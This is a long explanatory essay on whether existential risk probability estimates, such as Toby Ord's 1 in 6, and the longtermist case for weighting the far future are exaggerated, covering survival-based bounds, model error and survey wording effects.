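# Are existential risks exaggerated? Criticisms of the probability estimates and of giving the far future great weight

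## What the estimates say and how the case for the far future uses them

An existential catastrophe is an event that wipes out humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. Since the early 2000s, a small group of philosophers, scientists and forecasters has tried to estimate the probability of one, and several of them put it between ten and twenty per cent this century. Some of them also argue that the future at stake is so large that even a tiny reduction in that probability outweighs almost any ordinary good. Critics dispute the estimates, the argument based on them, or both.

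The definition goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and covers more than extinction. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, distinguishes four kinds of existential catastrophe. Humanity might die out early, survive but stagnate permanently, reach technological maturity in a form that is bad and can't be fixed, or reach it in good shape and then ruin its prospects. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would therefore count even if it killed no one. If a war killed nine people in ten but the survivors eventually rebuilt, it would not be an existential catastrophe.

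Nobody can calculate the chance of such an event from past cases, so the figures in this debate are subjective probabilities. They express how strongly someone believes that something will happen, whether or not data or a model supports that belief. Bostrom's standard is the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer would hold on current evidence. He compares the situation to a cave that may contain a hungry lion. Someone who cannot tell whether it does has reason to treat the cave as unsafe, even if it turns out to be empty.

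### The best-known estimates

The most quoted figures come from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, which includes a table of his best guesses for the next hundred years. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) went through most of the rows in *#72*, a podcast interview with Ord for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. MichaelA (2020), a forum writer, discussed the rest in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*.

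| Source of the catastrophe | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemic | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other human-made risks (such as nanotechnology or a lasting dystopia) | 1 in 50 |
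| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| Human-made risks nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 |
| All risks together | 1 in 6 |

Ord puts natural risks as a whole at roughly 1 in 10,000 per century, largely because humans have already survived some 2,000 centuries of them. Almost all of his total comes from the four largest rows. The remaining risks add up to about a third of one per cent. Nuclear war and climate change, which many readers would name first, together contribute 0.2 percentage points. The argument over whether "1 in 6" is inflated is therefore mostly about future technology, and partly about dangers that no one has yet described.

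The largest estimate in the table is the product of two guesses. Ord gives a 50% chance that people will build something more intelligent than humanity this century and, if they do, a 20% chance that humanity loses control of its future as a result.

He attaches caveats to the table. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he had deliberately kept these subjective estimates separate from the scientific figures elsewhere in the book, and that a reader could accept his account of each risk without having to accept his number. He published them anyway because he thought it almost irresponsible to call a risk serious without saying whether he meant one in a million or something far higher. In the table's caption, he asks readers to take each figure as the right order of magnitude, though it "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". For artificial intelligence, that means about 3% to 30%. MichaelA,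 who admires the book, suspects that even this is too precise, and that doubt about the order of magnitude itself may still be appropriate after years of research. That seems right, at least for the human-made risks.

Ord's total of 1 in 6 assumes that people will recognise these dangers and act on them. If the world mostly kept ignoring them, his figure would be about 1 in 3. He also dates a catastrophe to the point of no return, so if warming passed that point in this century and destroyed civilisation three centuries later, he would count it in this century's total. In *The Precipice Revisited* (February 2024), Ord judged that climate risk had fallen, that nuclear risk had risen, and that the changes for pandemics and artificial intelligence were mixed. He issued no new table because the original estimates were heavily rounded and none had moved far.

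An older estimate puts the chance of human extinction before 2100 at 19%. This was the median best guess in an informal survey of participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008, reported by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*. For individual causes, the median was 5% for superintelligent AI, 5% for weapons built with molecular nanotechnology, 2% for an engineered pandemic and 1% for nuclear war. Sandberg and Bostrom advise taking the results "with a grain of salt". They excluded blank answers, although some people who skipped a question may have meant zero. The participants were also not a random sample of experts, and Bostrom later conceded that their views might not represent those of the wider community.

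This matters because writers have since relied a good deal on the survey. When Bostrom wrote in 2013 that estimates of 10–20% were "fairly typical" among those who had examined the issue, he cited the survey and the extinction rate of 0.1% a year that the British government's Stern Review on climate change had used to calculate a discount rate. That rate compounds to about 9.5% over a century. Neither the survey nor the Stern Review's rate amounts to an independent study of how likely extinction is.

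The highest of the famous estimates concerns a setback to civilisation, not extinction. In his 2003 book *Our Final Century*, Martin Rees, the cosmologist and Astronomer Royal, put the odds that our present civilisation will survive the century at "no better than 50-50", as quoted in Tickell's sceptical review, *A darker future for our pale blue dot*. Interviewed for Vision's *Our Fragile Future*, Rees described a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war and said he thought it unlikely that everyone would be wiped out. Such a setback is an existential catastrophe only if humanity never recovers from it.

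These three figures therefore measure different things. The 2008 respondents estimated the chance of extinction by 2100; Ord estimated the chance of extinction or any other permanent loss of potential over the century from 2020; Rees estimated the chance of a collapse or severe setback, recoverable or not. People confuse the three when they cite them. The headline of *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023) uses "extinction" where Ord wrote "existential catastrophe", and Ord's own interviewers introduced his table as a list of chances of extinction. Critics make similar mistakes. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) labels Rees's number correctly in a footnote, but a few pages later lists Rees among those who think overall existential risk is very high.

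### The argument as a product

A one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe would alarm most people without any philosophical argument. But the claim that reducing this chance should come before nearly everything else depends on how much would be lost. The moral philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the second difference was much greater, because the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years and only the second war would prevent all the history that could fill that time.

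To turn this into a priority, proponents use expected value: the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed. A lottery ticket with a 1% chance of £300 has an expected value of £3. For an action that makes catastrophe less likely, the calculation comes to:

value of the action = change in probability × value of the future secured × weight given to later lives

Bostrom's 2013 example fills in each term. Suppose the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time. That makes 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Now suppose that some action lowers the chance of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10^-8. Then

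10^16 lives × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives

so the action is worth, in expectation, as much as saving a hundred million people. Bostrom regards these inputs as conservative, since they leave out settlement of other planets and minds that run on computers. With such minds included, his lower bound for the future rises to 10^54 years of experience.

The third term does not appear in the sum because Bostrom sets it to one. He assumes that a life of a given length and quality has the same value regardless of when the person lives, and whether the person already exists or would exist only because of our choices. He acknowledges that this is a simplification. From this assumption he draws the rule of thumb that anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humankind should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. He does not claim that the rule overrides every other moral end.

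This calculation uses the *change* in probability, not Ord's 1 in 6. The 10^-8 is an illustration, not an estimate of what any particular project would achieve. The level of risk matters indirectly, because it limits how much risk can be removed and because a large risk may be easier to reduce than a tiny one. But even if we knew for certain that the risk was 1 in 6, we could still have no idea whether spending a given billion dollars would lower it.

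### Strong longtermism

Longtermism is the view that benefiting the far future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism goes further. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) is its standard statement and sets out two versions. The axiological version, which concerns value, holds that in the most important decisions people face today, the best options are those with the best effects on the far future. The deontic version, which concerns duty, holds that far-future effects are "the most important determinant of what we should do", in the words of the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*. Both are meant to hold even if the far future begins only a hundred years from now.

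The first premise is that the expected number of future people is vast. If there is a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts the billion years until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, with ten billion lives in each century, the expected number is at least 10^14 (a hundred trillion). Allowing for space settlement and digital minds, Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10^24, according to the *Paper summary* on the Effective Altruism Forum.

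The second premise is moral. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, a plainer version of the argument, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) state that the importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens. They think that if you could spare either one person from torture in ten years or two people in a hundred years, and the choice had no other effects, you should clearly spare the two.

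A third premise is that some actions change the far future predictably. Greaves and colleagues accept that most effects of what people do fade or become impossible to trace. They reply that some states of the world, including extinction, persist once they come about, as a golf ball blown around a green stays put once it drops into a hole. An action that changes the probability of extinction therefore changes the far future predictably, even if its other effects can't be predicted.

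Their worked example is an asteroid defence system that would cost $20 billion and halve the chance of an extinction-level impact this century, from one in a million to one in two million. Multiplied by 10^14 expected people, that reduction is worth 50 million lives, at $400 each. They also consider artificial intelligence. If £1 billion of grants could cut the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 0.001%, a £10,000 donation would do as much good as saving 10,000 lives, compared with roughly four for the best conventional charities. The asteroid figure at least starts from a hazard that astronomers can measure, whereas the AI result depends entirely on the assumed effect of the grants.

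Greaves and colleagues get from what is best to what people must do by adding the principle that morality requires an action if it has far better effects than the alternatives and involves comparatively little extra sacrifice for the agent. They think acting to benefit the far future resembles wading into a shallow pond to save a drowning child.

### Where the critics aim

Sceptics about the numbers dispute the first term. They argue that the chance of catastrophe is much lower than Ord thinks, that nobody can know it, or that the proposed actions would not change it. Some objections to the second term concern the length of the future. Thorstad, for example, calls Bostrom's multiplication misleading because humanity would also have to survive every later century. Other objections question whether extra lives add value at all. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (Lewis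 2018) points out that the usual case assumes that creating a person who enjoys fifty happy years is as good as giving fifty more happy years to somebody already alive, and many people reject that. Those who would discount later well-being dispute the third term.

A person can also accept every number but refuse to multiply them. Some decision theorists think that people are permitted to be averse to risk, or that tiny chances of enormous payoffs should not determine choices. Some moral philosophers accept that reducing existential risk does the most good but deny that this settles what anyone must do, because of people's rights, their own projects, or duties to repair past wrongs.

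Thorstad notes that many of these moral objections are too weak to offset the size of the estimates. If future lives count for only a tenth as much, Bostrom's hundred million lives become ten million, which is still a great many. An objection that only reduces one term in the calculation has to reduce it by several orders of magnitude, unless another objection has already lowered the total. Only a view that sets the value of additional people at zero avoids this problem, and even then not completely. Greaves and colleagues reply that someone with that view should still care about lasting changes to how future people live, such as which values powerful AI systems end up with.

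Since the terms are separate, a person can believe that the probability is high without accepting longtermism, or the reverse. Someone could accept every estimate in Ord's table, give no weight to anyone not yet born, and still want governments to spend heavily on these risks, because some eight billion people are alive now. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the case does not need talk of one chance in 10^20, because the destruction of everything people value and every tradition they have tried to protect is bad enough.

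Conversely, someone can just as coherently accept low estimates of the risk and still give the far future great weight, because the case for doing so hardly depends on a risk as high as Ord's 1 in 6. The asteroid example starts from a risk of one in a million and still yields a cost of $400 a life. *Strong longtermism is simply correct*, a defence on the Effective Altruism Forum, contends that disputing the size of the future is unlikely to defeat the case, since a credence of only one in 10^16 that the future will hold 10^56 people already gives 10^40 expected people.

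Ord does need something like the 1 in 6 estimate for a different claim, the one in his title. As *Critical review of The Precipice* observes, his thesis is that humanity is passing through a relatively short period of uniquely high and unsustainable risk. He accepts that a risk of only 1% a century would still deserve serious attention, but a period at that level could last a very long time. At 1 in 6 a century, it could last only a handful of centuries before humanity either reduced the risk or succumbed to it.

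## Whether a probability of extinction can be justified

Ord presents his 1 in 6 as a considered judgement. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, for artificial intelligence, nothing available can justify such an estimate well enough to guide public policy. They reissued the essay in October 2026 because p(doom), the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, had become so prominent in public debate. In the new preface they write that current estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024.

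### Three ways to defend an estimate

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster who wants to convince a sceptic of a probability of extinction can argue from past cases, derive the probability from a model, or offer it as a personal judgement.

Insurers estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form the reference class, the set of past cases that supplies a base rate for the new one. Insurers still have to choose the class, such as drivers in the same city or of the same age, but Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. The choice matters more in politics. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro looked unprecedented in 2015, but a forecaster could class it with failed negotiations or with withdrawals from international agreements.

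People have tried to estimate the risk from AI using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Two defensible classes can also give very different answers, with no way to tell from the data which class is right. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) collects fossil-based rates of up to 1.8 extinctions per million years for a typical mammal species, or about 1 in 5,600 per century. But the other human species that met ours have all died out, and our ancestors probably drove some of them to extinction. Someone who thinks of advanced AI as a more capable newcomer will prefer this second class and get a far higher number.

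A reliable model can make up for a lack of past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of asteroid impacts. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as energy rises, so they can extrapolate to impacts too rare for anyone to have seen. They can then use data from nuclear weapons tests and a few assumptions from physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky for a long time and cause agriculture to collapse worldwide. Astronomers can also look for the asteroids themselves. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, note that these searches now matter more for estimating the hazard than counting and dating craters.

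Even plenty of data would not be enough to justify an estimate without an understanding of the physics. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal takes the death tolls from over 13,000 terrorist attacks across fifty years, which follow a clear statistical pattern, and extends the pattern to the whole human population. This gives a 3 in a billion chance that terrorism causes extinction in the next fifty years. titotal advises against taking this result seriously. The recorded death tolls span about three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation covers seven more, so a slight downward bend in the trend would make the answer a thousand times smaller, while new weapons could make it much larger. Even the asteroid estimate is incomplete. Scientists can estimate how often a very large asteroid will hit the Earth if nobody intervenes, but titotal points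 out that they have no reliable way to estimate whether people would manage to deflect it.

Models of AI are much weaker. Several assume that a human-level system would need about as many computations as a human brain, then make further assumptions about how many that is. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this far more tenuous than the asteroid calculation. This approach also addresses only when such a system might arrive, not whether people could control it.

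That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In their view, a subjective estimate still needs past cases or a model behind it, and calling it subjective only lets the forecaster avoid explaining it. They also question whether a forecaster's good track record can justify an estimate, because skill at predicting elections may not carry over to extinction, and the usual scoring methods cannot detect someone who greatly overestimates the probability of very rare events.

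### Why public policy might need more

Even if much of this is true, the estimates could still be useful to, say, a private donor, who can act on a hunch. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and say they have no objection to extinction forecasts as an academic exercise or as an aid to companies. They object to basing government policy on them, because they think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They argue that a policymaker who acts on a forecast must be able to explain it to the public, so the forecaster has to provide an explanation. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would burden particular people and companies for the sake of a speculative benefit.

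The argument is therefore strongest against coercive policies and much weaker against, for example, a government research grant. It also sets a standard that governments often fail to meet in other areas. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on risk assessment, points out that because doing nothing is also a choice, risk managers often have to use imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from experts' qualitative judgements.

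Narayanan and Kapoor agree that there is nothing wrong in principle with assigning a probability to a unique event. They call their argument empirical and allow that better evidence could in theory change their conclusion. In the 2026 preface they add that they don't accuse forecasters of intending to mislead, and that quantifying forecasts is generally good. Narayanan himself advises an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. They recommend that governments adopt AI policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and would be beneficial even if the risk were negligible.

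A commenter on the essay asked why the policies should not also have to be beneficial if the risk were high. It is a good question, especially since Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Their partial answer is that people who want to restrict others' freedom bear the burden of proof, but that principle is about who has to justify what and provides no evidence that the risk is low.

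### What survival so far shows about natural risks

Ord bases his low estimate of natural extinction risk largely on humanity's long survival. If natural causes together produced a high rate of extinction, humanity would have been very unlikely to survive 200,000 years. This argument doesn't require a separate model of each danger, and it covers even hazards that nobody has identified.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues turn this into a bound. Suppose that the chance of natural extinction is the same every year, and call the rate μ (mu). The probability of surviving for at least t years is then e^(−μt). To find a rate that we can almost certainly rule out, set the probability of surviving 200,000 years to one in a million:

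e^(−μ × 200,000) = 10^−6

μ = 13.8 ÷ 200,000 = 6.9 × 10^−5

The upper bound on the extinction rate is about 1 in 14,000 per year. At any higher rate, humanity would have had less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long. Ruling out all rates that would have given humanity less than a one-in-ten chance produces a tighter but less certain bound.

| Survival record | Yearly bound (one-in-a-million test) | Yearly bound (one-in-ten test) |
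|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years, from modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 87,000 |
| 315,000 years, from fossils in Morocco | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 137,000 |
| 2 million years, from the origin of the genus *Homo* | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 870,000 |

Over a century, the one-in-ten bounds in the top and bottom rows come to roughly 1 in 870 and 1 in 8,700. The second is close to Ord's figure of 1 in 10,000 for all natural risks. The tenfold gap comes from the choice of reference class, either our species or its whole lineage, but here both choices imply that natural extinction this century is very unlikely.

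Other evidence fits the bound. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions are more worrying, because by one estimate they happen once every 17,000 years. But the most severe eruption of the past two million years happened 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that human communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

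There is an obvious objection. If humanity had died out, nobody would be here to study its record, so observers will always find that their own species has survived. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, raise this problem, and Ćirković and colleagues illustrate it with numbers. Suppose that a huge eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given million years, and that humans have a 10% chance of surviving it. Among histories that still contain humans at the end, only about 9% include an eruption:

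(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.09

Survivors who accepted the 9% figure would underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that, for an event nobody could survive, we should have no confidence in probability estimates based on the historical record.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could affect their bound. They modelled early humans as needing some further step, such as language or science, before they could study their own past. If that step can happen at any time, the bound changes by less than a factor of two, however slowly the step tends to come. This is because, when extinction is frequent, the few species that reach the step must have reached it quickly, so their scientists would look back on a shorter history than ours. The bound fails only if the step is almost certain to take about 200,000 years. They find that implausible,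 partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) says he thinks there is no bias to correct. He accepts that, given that we are here, past disasters will appear less often in our record than their true rate implies. But life's long survival is itself evidence that the true rate is low, and he argues that the two effects cancel out. He compares it to a coin that lands tails a thousand times in a row, which should make anyone confident that heads is unlikely. His argument treats our existence at this late date as ordinary evidence. He acknowledges that someone might question this when the number of observers depends on the outcome, but he doesn't think the objection is a good one. The bound stays about the same whether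 Thomas or Snyder-Beattie and colleagues are right.

The bound doesn't cover risks from new technology, because it applies only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years, and the same formula, applied to that period with the one-in-ten test, rules out only extinction rates above about 2.9% a year. There is no such record for AI systems more capable than people.

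Snyder-Beattie and colleagues nevertheless conclude that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones. They use President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis were between one in three and even. If 0.1% of nuclear wars would cause extinction, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times their loosest bound on natural risk. But the 0.1% is only an assumption, and they admit that this part of their case relies far more on speculation. In estimating human-made risks, they are in the position that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

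### Whether a weak number is better than none

Some forecasters defend poorly supported probabilities because the alternative is vague words. Calling a risk "negligible" or "not urgent" already makes a claim about its probability, and readers will interpret the words differently. Readers can also see from numbers how people respond to news. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February, two weeks before the invasion. Some newspaper commentary over the same period suggested that Russia would invade, and some suggested that it would not.

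This is a good defence of forecasting wars, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't oppose. The invasion question had a clear answer within weeks, and forecasters had some guidance from other wars and military build-ups. Nuclear escalation is a better example for the forecasters, because it has only one wartime precedent and governments still have to judge how likely it is. But the defence shows only that numbers help people state and compare their beliefs, not that those beliefs are well founded.

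Other defenders say that critics who dismiss the estimates are implicitly assuming a probability near zero. That would be a mistake, since a lack of evidence for 10% is not evidence for one in a million. But it is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and choose a probability that is far too high. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and is asked for the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next fifty years. He says 5% because he doesn't want to sound overconfident. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his answer is about 700 times too high.

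A third reply comes from Bayesian decision theory, in which degrees of belief guide choices. On this view nobody can avoid having a probability, because every decision implies one. Suppose a $1 billion measure would certainly prevent a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of damage. Someone who cares only about expected cost should pay if the chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 10,000. A government that refuses to pay is acting as if the chance is lower, even if it never writes down a number.

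People who refuse to estimate the probability must still choose whether to act, but we can infer from their choice only that the implied probability is above or below a threshold, which is far less precise than a figure like 1 in 10. A government might also refuse a measure for other reasons, such as thinking it would violate people's rights. And the example assumes that the measure works. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed that policymakers need to know how much an intervention would change the risk, which p(doom) doesn't measure. For asteroids, we can calculate the risk with and without deflection. With AI it is hard even to define "doing nothing", because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them.

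The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz argues in *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common* that predictions are never facts, because there are no facts yet about the future. She says they are at best educated guesses, and often "power plays in disguise". She told The Irish Times in September 2026 that paying so much attention to forecasts of AI doom, and panicking over them, increases the risk, because frightened people may become paralysed or hand power to undeserving people who promise safety. She also takes the wide spread of the forecasts as a sign that "we are clueless".

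Her warning about power is worth taking seriously, although the interview gives no evidence of how large the effect is. Her claim about cluelessness is harder to defend, because she also thinks superforecasters, people with top records on short-run questions, are probably closer to the truth than forecasters who give higher numbers. Someone completely clueless could not say which group was closer. According to the publisher's summary of her book *Prophecy* (2026), she wants better preparation instead of more prediction. But governments cannot prepare equally for everything, so they still have to decide which dangers are likely enough to prepare for.

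### Ranges instead of single numbers

One alternative is to give a range instead of a single number. In the theory of imprecise probability, a person's belief about an event can be an interval, or a set of probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out. Someone might hold that the chance of a catastrophe lies between 1 in a million and 1 in 100 and decline to be more exact.

Compressing such a range into one number can be misleading. Narayanan and Kapoor note in a footnote that the standard scoring rules assume a forecaster has one true belief. They add that the rules reward a forecaster with a wide range for reporting its mean, even though the median may be closer to what we would ordinarily call their belief. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to 1 in a million, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The median is 0.01%, but the mean is 0.34%, almost all of which comes from the highest value.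 A reader who sees only "0.34%" can't tell that the forecaster thinks the true figure is probably far lower.

A range also shows whether the probability settles a decision. In the $1 billion example, the threshold was 1 in 10,000. The government should pay if the whole range is above that threshold, and should not if the whole range is below it. A range from one in a million to 1 in 100 includes the threshold, so the government needs another principle, such as guarding against the worst case or choosing a policy that does tolerably well across the range. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to take the second approach.

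Somebody has to choose the ends of a range, often with no better evidence than they would have had for a single number. A range wide enough to include every reasonable opinion about AI may not help with any decision that people disagree about. Ord's "factor of 3" in either direction avoids that problem only because it is much narrower than the disagreement among forecasters.

### When the calculation may be wrong

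Even a careful calculation may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this can matter more than the result. A report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion has really estimated the chance *if its argument is sound*. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

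Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and, if it is flawed, the disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the overall probability, making it about a thousand times higher than the report's. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is, if anything, optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones.

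High stakes don't prevent such errors. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model and predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

Ord and colleagues apply the formula to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might create a black hole that would consume the Earth. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis, has spoken of probabilities below 10^−40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Nobody can be that sure of an argument, so practically all the risk lies in the second term. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would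 have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it too bold to assume this without a further argument.

But nobody knows what to put in the second term either. In their first example, the answer of one in a million is the product of two guesses. If the chance of disaster given a flawed argument were one in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the overall probability would be 2 in a billion, barely different from the report's. Narayanan and Kapoor make the general point that no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong, so anyone who includes that possibility ends up relying on judgement. This applies to asteroids as well as to AI, though asteroid estimates depend much less on judgement.

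The possibility of model error also doesn't justify raising every estimate. Allowing for it raises very low probabilities, which have almost no room to fall, and lowers very high ones. Ord and colleagues say that it makes little difference to moderate probabilities, perhaps changing 10% to 10.001%. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for AI is open to a different doubt, because it didn't come from a well-tested calculation that could be corrected.

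Independent evidence can limit the second term. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon and the stars throughout their history, often at much higher energies than any collider produces, without destroying them. Similarly, even if every model of asteroids and volcanoes is wrong, humanity's 200,000 years of survival is good evidence that the total natural risk is small. Engineered pathogens and advanced AI have no comparable record, so a forecaster who is unsure of the models can't limit their risk in this way.

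## How wording, sampling and averaging change the estimate

Humanity has no long record of surviving new technologies, so most estimates of their risk come from asking people. The result depends on how researchers word the question, who agrees to answer, and how the answers are combined into one number.

### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute found the largest known effect of wording when it surveyed 912 US college graduates for comparison with the participants in its 2022 forecasting tournament. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

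In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first read ten examples of known probabilities, such as 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. They then filled in the X in "1 in X". This time the median was 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. Since 5% is 1 in 20, the estimate for extinction had fallen by a factor of 750,000.

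The examples contain no evidence about extinction, so at least one set of answers can't reflect a settled belief. But the follow-up both switched from percentages to odds and added the examples. People usually see odds used for lotteries and freak accidents, and percentages for elections and the weather, so the format alone might suggest a different range of answers. The examples might also have lowered the answers, whatever the format. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to show some people the same examples as percentages (0.0003% for lightning) and ask others for odds with no examples, or with commonplace ones such as 1 in 6 for rolling a six.

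The lower number, a 1 in 15 million risk of extinction from all causes, isn't more believable either. It is well below Ord's estimate for asteroids and comets alone, which is one of the few estimates that starts from measurements.

Whether experts would also change their answers matters more for the wider debate. They may be harder to influence, because many have thought about the question before and know that 0.1% and 1 in 1,000 are the same. But even a far weaker effect would be important. If experts' estimates fell by a factor of only 100, 3% would become about 1 in 3,300.

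No such test on experts seems to exist. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, defends its methods in its *FAQ* and says that it knows of only one case of the effect. It doubts that its respondents write 5% when they mean something minuscule, since a person whose real guess was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%. The college graduates' answers weaken this argument, because their median was 5% on one scale and 1 in 15 million on the other. AI Impacts has better evidence from researchers who have already thought a lot about the effects of superhuman machines. If high percentages were a mistake, more thought should lower them, but these researchers give similar or somewhat higher numbers. However, people who are already worried about AI probably spend more time thinking about it.

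AI researchers do respond to wording in other ways. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey in which each respondent randomly received one of three similar questions. The general version asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, with or without the phrase "within the next 100 years". When the question covered only a catastrophe caused by humans being unable to control advanced AI, the median was 10%. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is just one of the ways AI could cause the catastrophe. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

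Wording matters even more for dates. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024, reports that respondents saw an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For the automation of every occupation, the date was 2098. It is hard to see why machines that can do every task would need another 56 years before they could do every job, and the researchers who ran the survey say they don't know why the gap is so large.

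People can also leave out part of the question when they repeat the result. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines about the 2023 survey were all variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. But the question also covered permanent disempowerment. AI Impacts accepts that it can't tell how much of the probability respondents assigned to literal extinction, though it has some evidence that the share is low.

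The word "catastrophe" is even easier to misread. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The panel gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if current practices continue. But the survey counted harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, and a single severe hurricane can cost that much. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to these definitions could move some risks above or below 10%.

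### Why answers near zero drift upwards

People tend to give estimates that are too high when the right answer is close to zero, even if the question is well worded. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (Han and Budescu, 2022) reviews studies in which people overestimated rare events, underestimated very likely ones and avoided probabilities near 0 or 1.

Part of the explanation is that a probability can't be lower than zero. Someone who believes a risk is 0.1% can err downwards by at most 0.1 percentage points, but upwards by almost 100. Suppose a hundred people believe the risk is 0.1%, but ten of them carelessly write 10%. The mean of the hundred answers is then 1.09%, about eleven times too high, while the median is still 0.1%. People also tend to give answers closer to the middle of the scale when they feel they lack information, and anyone asked about human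 extinction lacks a great deal of it.

Forecasters sometimes correct for this by "extremizing", which means pushing answers back towards the ends of the scale. A common method converts the probability into odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) and raises them to a power γ (gamma):

corrected odds = (original odds)^γ

A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. The corrected probability is about 1.2% if γ is 1.5 and about 0.28% if γ is 2.

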